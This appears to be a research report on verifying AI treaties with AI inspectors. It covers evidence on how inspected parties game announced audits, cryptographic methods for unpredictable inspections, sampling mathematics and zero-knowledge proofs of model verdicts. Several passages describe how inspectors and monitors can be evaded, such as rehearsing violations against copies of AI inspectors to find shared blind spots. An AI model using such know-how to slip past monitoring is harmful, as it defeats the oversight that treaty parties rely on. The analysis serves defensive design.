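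Filter makers can also tolerate misses. In one of Graham-Cumming's tests, a filter caught 99.8% of 3,417 spam messages, so about seven got through. The recipient can delete and report those seven, and each report helps train the next version. Under a treaty, a single missed violation can be decisive and may never be discovered.

Spammers have no say in how a filter works. A provider can block a whole domain on suspicion, change the rules overnight and refuse to explain. Authors and reviewers have somewhat more power, since a conference needs their work. The protests at NeurIPS show that people may object to a concealed test even when they accept the rule it enforces. A rival state has the most power because it can refuse the inspector or leave the agreement, so many of the methods that work against spam can't be used on it.

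A treaty inspector has one advantage over a spam filter. A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message, but a state that fails an official inspection may lose the agreement, so the state can safely rehearse only on a private copy of the AI inspector.

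## Field studies of announced and surprise inspections

A party that knows when an inspection will happen, or what form it will take, can comply during the inspection and then go back to its usual conduct, so it may not need to deceive the inspector. Researchers have measured this behavior in cities, cars, factories and hospitals. The inspectors were instruments and people, so the results don't show how well an AI model would judge a company's files. But the designers of an AI inspector also have to decide how much warning to give, how far to vary the test, and who selects and pays the inspector.

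### A published monitoring calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the calendar a year ahead.

These monitors record nothing on the other five days, so Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of particles in the air. The sample covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when they had been far below it.

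A gap of 7% could change whether a county meets the limit. Suppose the monitored days average 14.8 micrograms per cubic meter, just under the limit of 15 that then applied. If the true level is 7% higher on the other five days, the average over all days is about 15.7, and the county passes when it should fail.

Little besides the monitoring calendar follows a six-day cycle, so other explanations are unlikely. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. After 490 sites closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. Local polluters had apparently been cutting back on those days rather than shifting the same pollution to other days.

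Local governments seem to have helped lower pollution on monitored days. They issue air quality warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common where many people worked in wood products, an industry that runs at about 60% of capacity and can easily postpone work. Postponing work would be expensive for coal power plants, which often run around the clock. A laboratory that can pause a forbidden training run for a day and resume it later is more like a wood products factory than a coal plant.

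The satellite passed once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured the whole column of air over a 10-kilometer square. A ground monitor averages the air at one point over 24 hours. Zou's figures are therefore good evidence that people responded to the monitoring schedule, but a rougher guide to how wrong the official readings were.

More frequent sampling seems to narrow the gap. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. A random calendar would be hard to keep secret because someone nearby must know the dates in advance to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. Local governments are among the parties with a reason to exploit that knowledge.

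Daily monitoring still fails if the inspected party can turn off the instrument. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A treaty that relied on power readings from AI chips would need rules for missing readings as well as incriminating ones.

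In the MIRI design for data centers, the verifying state picks records to examine only after the operator has committed to all of them. The operator can't time its good behavior to match the inspections, so it would have to behave well all the time.

### A test that the car could recognize

Emissions regulators used to approve new cars in a laboratory by running them on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected this test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls on fully only during the test, and on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*,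 the software recognized the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

Repeating the official test more often would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed every time. The detection rate was close to zero, so no inspection rate would have met the deterrence condition. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery, which came from a different kind of measurement, to researchers at West Virginia University. They worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) and in 2014 raised questions about the cars' emissions in actual use. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, on top of civil settlements.

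TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) concludes that all manufacturers, not only Volkswagen, were implicated in excess emissions. Most probably did not need software that recognized a test, because their engineers had tuned the engines for the narrow range of laboratory conditions, and the emission controls worked poorly outside that range.

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass an emissions test on ordinary roads, using portable instruments (European Commission Joint Research Centre). The procedure is public, but traffic, weather and hills differ from one drive to the next, so a car's software has no fixed sequence to detect. The laboratory limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. The rules phased in the road test by allowing new models to emit 2.1 times that limit at first and 1.5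 times from January 2020 (ICCT, 2016).

The cars approved under the road test are much cleaner. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not?*, analyzed 359,502 roadside measurements of passing cars from six European campaigns between 2021 and 2023. The newest diesel cars in good working order emitted so little nitrogen oxide that the instruments could barely distinguish it from background noise.

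This comparison of older and newer cars has no control group. The scandal brought prosecutions and bad publicity at about the same time as the new test, and the newer cars had less wear. Still, the earlier history suggests the form of the test mattered a great deal. According to TU Dresden, road emissions from new diesel cars rose for a long time even as laboratory limits became stricter.

The European remedy was to publish the test procedure but vary the conditions enough that running the emission controls was the practical way to pass. Agentic Witnessing is closer to the old laboratory test in that the Prover opens each session itself, so it always knows when it is being inspected and could prepare a special set of files. The file hashes would not show whether the company uses those files in its daily work.

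### Auditors whom the factory pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

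The auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not when one would come, much as in the theory of inspector leadership.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. Most of the reported readings fell just below the limit. When engineers rechecked these plants, 59% of their readings were above the limit. Factories paid less for an audit than all the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably made up the numbers.

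The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the factories seem to have responded more to the penalties than to the legal limits.

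The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result. The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

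Gujarat adopted random assignment of inspectors and rechecks as policy in January 2015, according to a later version of the study by Duflo and colleagues. But a party can still build a relationship with its inspector after a random assignment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies Chinese cities that signed contracts with the firms assigned to run their air monitoring stations. Pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing.

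The company that sells an AI model may want repeat business, even though the model itself has no stake in it. Rowstron's prototype, in which the Prover chooses and pays for the model, resembles the old system in Gujarat. If inspected parties can choose among models, vendors have a reason to offer a lenient one. Rechecking a random share of verdicts with a different model or with human experts would carry over directly to AI inspections, provided the inspected party lets them see the files.

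### Inspections at short notice

Surprise prevents advance preparation, but people can still change what they do once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, sends its surveyors without warning. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered 1,984 of these visits between 2008 and 2012, comparing Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during a visit had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points.

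The effect is small, and nobody recorded what the staff did differently. The Joint Commission also did not choose its dates at random, although the two groups of patients were similar. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while the surveyors were in the building. If so, even a surprise visit makes ordinary practice look better than it is, and an inspector learns more from evidence that existed before it arrived.

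The International Atomic Energy Agency uses short-notice random inspections at some plants that make uranium fuel. The operator regularly enters its shipments and receipts of nuclear material into an electronic "mailbox" and can't alter the entries later. Inspectors then arrive on randomly chosen dates and compare the material with the declarations, so the operator has to declare everything before knowing which entries they will check.

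No trial has measured how much these inspections deter diversion. The agency can't leave a random group of plants uninspected for comparison, and a diversion that escaped detection would not appear in its records.

Human inspectors also give some warning by traveling to the site and passing through its gate. An AI inspector already installed there could start within minutes. That would remove this source of warning, unless the host could tell from the machine's power use or network traffic that it had started.

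### More inspections or better targets

Random selection makes an inspection hard to anticipate, but it ignores what the inspector knows about where violations are likely. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect of losing that knowledge in the second Gujarat trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They increased inspections at a random group of factories. The regulator's own staff made the visits but could not choose which factories got the extra ones.

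*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes a trial in which 481 of 960 plants received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. These plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479.

Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it used its own judgment, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's choices to the results. In the model, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

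The finding that the extra visits had a small effect is fairly secure because it comes from a randomized comparison. The threefold advantage comes from a simulation that assumes the regulator picks its targets to reduce pollution as much as it can. Weak penalties may also explain part of the result. If the regulator seldom punishes ordinary violations, another visit to an ordinary violator deters little, no matter who chose to make it.

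The regulator achieved this advantage despite having poor information about which plants were polluting. But factories can't easily move, and a plant that has polluted for years is likely to pollute next year. A state planning a secret AI project, by contrast, can choose a site its rival has no reason to suspect.

Suppose five of 100 sites hide violations. The inspector suspects 20 sites, including four of the five violators, and always detects a violation at a site it visits. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of a visit is enough to deter a site from violating.

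| Visits in a year | Chance of a visit, suspected site | Chance of a visit, other site | Violators caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, at random among all sites | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10, all at suspected sites | 50% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 14, with 6 at suspected sites and 8 elsewhere | 30% | 10% | 1.3 |

Targeting catches four times as many of the existing violators as random selection. But a party that learns which sites are under suspicion can move its project to one of the other 80 and face no risk of a visit. The mixed plan keeps the chance of a visit at 10% everywhere and still uses what the inspector knows, but it requires four more visits.

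Targeted visits have another drawback between rival states. A state that suddenly asks to see an obscure warehouse reveals that it has a reason to suspect the site, and perhaps that it has a spy or an intercepted message. It could hide the request among random visits, but only if its rival can't tell which visits were chosen at random. The rival then couldn't check that the random selection was fair.

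## Random selection that both sides can check

If the inspecting state chooses what to examine, the inspected state may suspect it of choosing whatever it most wants to spy on. But letting the inspected state choose would allow it to steer the inspection away from any violation. Cryptographers have developed methods of random selection that no party can steer and every party can check afterwards.

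### Drawing a number together

In the simplest method, each side names a number and they add the two together. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau compare this to rock-paper-scissors in their survey *SoK* (2023). It is fair only if both players move at the same instant, because a side that sees the other's number first can choose its own to produce any total it likes. Commitments remove this advantage. Suppose two states want to pick one of 1,000 records and one of ten inspectors:

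1. The inspected state numbers its records from 0 to 999 and publishes a hash of each. The states also agree on a pool of inspectors, numbered from 0 to 9.
2. Each state secretly picks one random number for the record and another for the inspector. It adds its own name and a long random string, and publishes a hash of the whole. The string stops its rival from finding the numbers by trying every possibility, and the name stops its rival from copying the hash.
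3. Once both hashes are public, each state reveals what it hashed, and the other checks it.
4. The states add their numbers and keep the last three digits for the record and the last digit for the inspector. If they picked 417 and 836 for the record, the total is 1,253 and they examine record 253. If they picked 6 and 8 for the inspector, they use inspector 4.

If both states reveal their numbers, the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. Each state therefore needs to trust only its own choice. The first step has to come before the others because otherwise a state could undo the result by renumbering its records or replacing an inspector after the draw.

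### When the last side refuses to reveal

The state that reveals second knows the result before its rival does. If it dislikes the result, it can claim that its computer has failed and ask for a new draw. If each draw has a 30% chance of exposing a violation, one refusal reduces the chance to 9%, and two reduce it to 2.7%. Choi and colleagues point out that a refusal looks exactly like an honest breakdown. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, describes all protocols for joint draws as essentially patches for this weakness.

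*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomizes the order in which parties reveal, so that nobody can count on being last. This helps less with only two parties, since a cheating state would still be last in about half of the draws.

Another remedy is to punish refusal. Commercial systems can require a deposit that a silent participant loses. Baker and colleagues note that the parties to a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make it a violation of procedure. But a penalty also punishes participants who go silent because of an honest breakdown, and Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker might block a victim's message to get the victim punished. To avoid relying on penalties, each state could split its number among five neutral countries so that any three could reconstruct it. The draw could then go ahead without the missing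 state, although three dishonest countries could learn the number early.

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum shows how hard it is to set the right penalty. It uses a draw called RANDAO to decide who will add the next blocks of transactions. Each participant's secret key fixes its contribution in advance, so the participant can only publish its block or withhold it and lose the reward. Alpturer and Weinberg explain in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) that anyone who controls the last k turns before a draw can choose among 2ᵏ results. If a violator controlled two turns, and each of the four results had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the violator could avoid exposure more than 99% of the time.

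Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, calculate that manipulation is more profitable when a participant can recover part of the lost reward later, or when several turns in a row are worth more than the same number of separate turns. They also show that heavier penalties for missing the last turns can make honesty the best strategy, or nearly the best. These results come from models, and missed turns are rare on Ethereum. The right penalty also depends on what a party could gain by refusing, and rivals would find that hard to estimate for a secret weapons program.

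### Delay functions

A *verifiable delay function* removes the opportunity to refuse. It takes a set time to compute, even with extra computers, because each step uses the result of the one before. It also produces a proof that anyone can check quickly.

Suppose the two states publish their numbers within a ten-minute window, and the function then takes 24 hours to turn the combined numbers into a result. Before the window closes, neither state can work out how its number will affect the result, so they don't need commitments. A state also gains nothing by staying silent, because it can't predict how that will affect the result.

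A state might own faster hardware than its rival expects. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, calculate that many of the delays proposed for blockchains, which last a few seconds, are too short to stop an attacker who can profit by buying faster machines. Inspections can use longer delays. Even a state with hardware ten times faster than expected would need 2.4 hours to compute the 24-hour function, far longer than the ten-minute window.

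The states could also use a delay only as a backup, by committing to their numbers in a form that the other side can force open after a day of computing. *RANDGENER* repeats a warning that, under this approach, a participant who withholds its number still learns the result before everyone else. Learning it early is harmless if the draw selects among records that nobody can change any longer, but it would give a host a day's warning of a visit.

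Bonneau reports proving in 2025, with three colleagues, that a fair draw requires a delay function when most participants may be dishonest. Two rival states face essentially the same problem, because one honest state out of two is not a majority, so they need a delay, an enforceable penalty or help from outsiders. Delay functions rest on fairly new mathematical assumptions, but the cryptocurrency network Chia has used one since 2021.

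### Public beacons

Outsiders can help by running a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. Two states can agree to use the number a beacon will publish at noon next Tuesday, so neither has anything to withhold. But they have to trust the operator. Choi and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could use a secret key to predict numbers that look random to everyone else.

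The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Each output includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST can't secretly change an old output. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists audits among the beacon's uses, because a public draw prevents auditors from biasing a selection and audited parties from knowing it in advance. NIST still labels the current version a beta.

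NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder also built CURBy, a beacon that gets its randomness from measurements of entangled photons. NIST reported in June 2025 that CURBy produced numbers in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts during its first 40 days. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) explains that three parties share the process so that no single party controls the output. But NIST and the university are two of the three, and a rival of the United States might not accept that arrangement.

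The third party is drand, a network better suited to rivals because many organizations run it together. drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives their number as 15 and calls the coalition the League of Entropy. Their computers hold shares of a secret key that no one has in full. In March 2025, according to Bonneau, there were 20 computers, and any 11 could produce the signature that supplies each random number. The signature is the same whichever 11 take part. Cloudflare, an internet company that helped set up the network, explains that a smaller group cannot predict or bias the number. However, dishonest operators who controlled 11 computers could predict every future number, and operators who controlled 10 could stop the service by refusing to sign.

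The original drand network publishes a random number every 30 seconds, and a newer one, announced in drand (2023), publishes one every three seconds. The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed no downtime in the 90 days to February 28, 2026, and the League has planned maintenance through the end of 2026. Cloudflare lists protection against quantum computers as future work, so drand's current design may not suit a treaty meant to last for decades.

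Rivals could use the same method with operators of their own choosing. Suppose each side appoints seven operators, neutral countries appoint another seven, and any 11 of the 21 can sign. Either side would then need the help of four neutral operators to predict or block the numbers.

### Keeping a visit secret until it begins

A joint draw would warn the host of a visit, because the host learns the result at the same time as the inspecting state. A *verifiable random function* lets the inspecting state draw alone and still prove that it drew fairly. The state uses a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking number, along with a proof that the number is correct. Only the state can compute the number, but anyone can check the proof, and each input has only one valid number. Choi and colleagues describe how Algorand, a blockchain, uses these functions for a private lottery in which a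 participant wins if its number falls below a target.

An inspecting state could fix its key when the treaty begins. Each week it would apply the key to a new beacon value and visit the host if the result fell in the lowest tenth of the range. The host couldn't predict these visits. On arrival, the inspectors would show proof that the result called for a visit, so the inspecting state couldn't falsely claim that a week had been selected.

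The inspecting state could still skip a visit, and game theorists expect it to be tempted to once the host complies. To prevent this, the treaty could require the state to publish the proofs for all 52 weeks at the end of each year. The state must also guard its key, because a host that stole the key could predict each visit as soon as the beacon published that week's value.

The table shows what each party may know under these methods.

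| Information | Who may know it beforehand |
|---|---|
| The pool of inspectors, the odds and the method of drawing | Everyone |
| The hashes of the records | Everyone |
| Each state's number in a joint draw with commitments | Only that state, until both have committed |
| The record and inspector that a joint draw will select | Nobody |
| The time and place of a surprise visit | Only the inspecting state |

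None of these methods requires anyone to hide how an inspector works. The parties can examine every model in the pool as closely as they like, so drawing one at random reduces transparency much less than keeping the inspector secret.

### Recording first and sampling later

A random draw works best when the inspected party can no longer change what the draw might select. Cankaya sums up the MIRI design for data centers as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Deleting an incriminating record doesn't help the operator, because the verifying state already holds hashes of all the traffic and an operator that can't produce the data behind one of them fails the challenge.

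The verifying state issues these challenges itself, so the operator might worry that the state is looking for one particular customer's data. To limit this risk, the two sides could draw most of the sample jointly and allow only a few targeted challenges.

In the simplest version of the design, each hash covers a group of network packets rather than a whole file, so a draw would have to select a run of hashes long enough to contain complete files. The sample also covers only traffic that passes the recording devices. Cankaya assumes that the operator has no other way to communicate with the monitored computers. Guards and physical inspections would have to ensure this.

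### How many records to check

Let p be the share of records that contain violations, d the chance that the inspector detects a violation when it sees one, and n the number of records checked. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

Cankaya uses this formula for a perfect inspector, with d equal to 1. If 1% of records contain violations, 300 checks will find at least one 95% of the time. The table shows how the result changes when d is lower.

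| Violations the inspector detects | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 5% | 14% | About 6,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No number suffices |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand, which makes sampling practical for a large data center.

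Random checks are much less likely to find violations when they are rare. If only 0.1% of records contain violations, even a perfect inspector has a 26% chance of finding at least one in 300 checks, and needs about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a forbidden training run, which would leave many records, than at detecting a single request for help with a weapon.

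More checks also produce more false alarms. An inspector that wrongly flags 1% of lawful records raises about 3 false alarms in 300 checks and about 60 in 6,000.

The 14% figure assumes that the inspector has an independent 5% chance of detecting each violation. As with repeated inspections, extra checks don't help if the party sticks to a kind of violation that the inspector always misses.

### A pool that every party can study

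Even when the draw is fair, a party with copies of every inspector in the pool can test a planned violation against all of them. If the party goes ahead only when every inspector misses the violation, it doesn't matter which one the draw selects.

This search takes longer when the inspectors' blind spots overlap less. Suppose each of ten inspectors misses 20% of the possible versions of a violation. If their misses are independent, only about one version in ten million will get past all ten. If they share a blind spot that covers 15% of the versions, the party will need about seven attempts on average. The language models in Kohli's panel were much closer to the second case, at least in their ordinary mistakes.

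A random draw is more useful if the best violation the party can find gets past only nine of the ten inspectors. Suppose 1% of records contain such violations and the tenth inspector always detects them. If the states draw one inspector to judge all 300 sampled records, they have a 9.5% chance of finding at least one violation. If they draw a new inspector for each record, the chance rises to 26% for the same amount of work. Having all ten inspectors judge every sampled record raises it to 95%, but takes ten times as much work and produces more false alarms.

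The states could also screen committed records with newer inspectors, as Cankaya proposes, after both sides have examined the inspectors. But a guilty operator could privately test a proposed inspector on its old records and veto it if it flagged any. A treaty could limit this by allowing objections only on stated grounds, such as a leak or a hidden instruction, and having a neutral laboratory check each objection.

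## Proving properties of an undisclosed inspector

A neutral laboratory could update the inspector in secret so that the inspected parties couldn't rehearse against it, but then they also couldn't search the update for leaks, hidden instructions or bias toward a rival. Cryptographers can prove certain facts about a program without revealing it, which might restore some of those checks.

### Committing to a secret rule

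In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) dealt with a similar conflict in automated decisions. They wanted *procedural regularity*, which their 2016 summary of the work, *accountable algorithms*, defines as deciding every case under a rule announced beforehand. The decision-maker can publish a commitment to the rule, which announces it without disclosing it.

Suppose a tax office wants to hide how it selects returns for audit, because taxpayers who knew the rule could avoid triggering it. Before the tax year begins, the office publishes a commitment to the rule. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to that taxpayer's return, produces that decision. Taxpayers never see the rule, but they can check that the office didn't change it for them. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk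 on the protocol, points out that the commitments and proofs also form a log that overseers can examine later.

Others have applied the idea where secrecy is even harder to give up. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* uses it for court-ordered surveillance, which judges keep secret so that the targets don't find out. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers access to encrypted data under rules that may themselves be secret. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) give an example in which someone commits to a hidden economic mechanism and proves they evaluated it properly.

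These methods show that the decision-maker used one rule for everyone, but not that the rule is fair. For example, an office that audits everyone named Smith is applying its rule consistently, but the rule is unfair.

### From a neural network to a proof

A tax rule may consist of a few dozen conditions, whereas a language model does billions of multiplications for each word. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a prover handles a computation of this size. For an inspector, the steps would be:

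1. The laboratory publishes a commitment to the inspector's weights. It can reuse this commitment for every proof until the weights change.
2. It rewrites the model's computation as equations in whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around on a clock. This requires rounding the weights. Matrix multiplications become sums of products, and functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
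3. It runs the inspector on the files, records every intermediate value, and computes a proof that these values satisfy all the equations.
4. The parties check the proof against the verdict and the commitments to the weights and files.

Most provers for large models rely on the *sumcheck protocol*, which verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. A sum of 4,096 products, for example, takes 12 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number, and the prover must reply with a short formula consistent with that number and its earlier claims. A prover that started with a false total is extremely unlikely to stay consistent to the end.

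The intermediate values take up far more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, they need about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, so the software has to process the model one layer at a time.

The proof is about the rounded model, which may disagree with the original in borderline cases, so the parties would have to agree that the rounded version is legally the official inspector.

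A more serious difficulty is that whoever computes the proof needs both the weights and the files, which the proof hides only from whoever checks it. If the operator computes it, the operator gets the weights and can rehearse for the inspection, while a rival computing it would see the files. A neutral laboratory would see both, which is the problem an AI inspector was supposed to solve. Cryptographers can run a model on data that no single party sees in full, but Duddu and He put the reported overhead at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). In practice, the laboratory would probably have to compute the proof inside sealed hardware.

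### Verdicts and test scores

The simplest useful statement to prove is that the committed inspector produced this verdict from the committed files. An operator that receives such a proof knows that nobody substituted a harsher model for its inspection or altered the verdict, but it doesn't learn whether the inspector is any good.

A proved test score gives some evidence of that. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which an auditor and a model's trainer first agree on how to calculate the score. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that. The trainer therefore can't tune the model to the test, but can prove the committed model's score on it. The same method can prove the difference between a model's scores on two groups of cases, such as files from two countries.

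The laboratory can also prove that a new version scores better than a committed earlier one. This is weaker than proving that the two agree. If the old inspector is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one on 92, they could still give different verdicts on as many as 18. To prove agreement, the laboratory would have to prove both inspectors' verdicts on every case and show that they match, which takes about twice as much computation as proving one inspector's verdicts.

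Full agreement isn't desirable either, since an update that fixes a blind spot has to disagree with the old inspector there. The parties could require agreement only on cases of lawful conduct that the old inspector passed. This would protect honest parties from new false alarms in those cases without requiring the new inspector to repeat the old one's misses.

### Proofs about training

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024) built ZkAudit, a system for proving how a model was trained. The trainer commits to every item of training data and uses public randomness to fix the order in which the items will be used. For each batch, the trainer proves that it updated the weights correctly, and after training, it commits to the final weights. Auditors can then ask any question they can express as a function of the data and weights, such as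 whether the data include a certain copyrighted work, and the trainer returns the answer with a proof.

ZkAudit worked on small image classifiers and recommender systems, for as little as $108 and $10 respectively. Proofs of fairness have started with even simpler models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a trainer built a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and its training data confidential.

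Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned data. A laboratory could follow the agreed procedure exactly on data that one state had tampered with and still produce a valid proof of training.

Proofs of training also conflict with secrecy. If the parties know the data and the procedure, they can train close substitutes for the hidden inspector and rehearse against those. If the data stay secret, a proof shows only that the laboratory used whatever data it had committed to, and that the data have any properties the auditors thought to ask it to prove.

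### What the proofs cost

Early proof systems were far too slow for language models. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes a new pass for every token it generates, so a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, according to an estimate repeated in *DiFR* (2025). Newer systems avoid much of this work by proving a whole answer at once.

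In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In August, the company Attestable announced it could prove the output of Gemma 4 31B, a model of that size, at 53 tokens per second on a single chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system can handle at most 16,000 tokens at a time and requires whole-number arithmetic for matrix multiplications.

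The table compares recent systems. The figures come from different hardware and text lengths, so they show only rough magnitudes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves a step of *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts an existing model.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | A whole answer | 270 million | 0.7–0.9 seconds per token | 1–3.7 seconds |
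| Attestable | A whole answer | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token | Not given |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on one text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 249 seconds | Under 4 seconds |

Liang and colleagues obtained their figure by adding up the results of separate tests of the model's components rather than timing one complete proof. The figure also leaves out the initial commitment to the weights, which would take about half an hour for a model of that size.

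Reruns by other researchers can be slower. Xia and colleagues measured verification times of 12 to 47 seconds for VeriLoRA, depending on the model and the length of the text. For zkLLM, they estimated that proving one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 25 minutes, whereas *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for a model of that size. The two proving times aren't strictly comparable because Xia and colleagues used a modified version of the code and extrapolated from a single layer.

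They also found that proving a layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. With VeriLoRA, a proved fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as an ordinary one, well above the about 1,000 times that its developers reported.

If an inspector had to process 500,000 tokens of code and documents, the proof would take four or five days at DeepProve's speed, even with a model much too small for the job. At Attestable's speed it would take under three hours, but the inspector would have to read the material in pieces of 16,000 tokens and might miss a violation visible only across several files. Proving a score on 1,000 short test texts, at 131 seconds each, would take about 36 hours on one chip.

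These delays would be too long for a chatbot but acceptable for an inspectorate that issues a few verdicts a year. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and sampling or trusted hardware for a constant stream of decisions.

Proving only a sample of answers takes much less computation. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a small random selection of a commercial model's answers, which slows the service by about 1%. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often wouldn't save it much money. A corrupt inspector, however, might need to give only one false verdict, so the laboratory should prove every verdict, or at least record enough to prove any that a party disputes.

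Proofs of training are feasible if the laboratory only fine-tunes an existing open model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps. Its method combines the step proofs into one that a laptop can check in about 0.13 seconds.

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a run that trains a leading model from scratch would multiply the run's cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think that sampling could reduce the burden on the trainer to 2% to 10% of the training cost, and that a working prototype is about three years away. In their design, the trainer commits to intermediate results during the run, and an auditor later picks some of them for proof. If 1% of all the values have been altered, checking 4,605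 chosen at random almost always reveals it, but the check can miss a much rarer alteration.

### Trusted hardware as a cheaper rival

A trusted execution environment can attest to many of the same statements by signing a verdict or a test score together with the fingerprint of the hidden inspector. Duddu and He explain that the signature also covers a fresh random number chosen by the checker, so the laboratory can't reuse an old signature.

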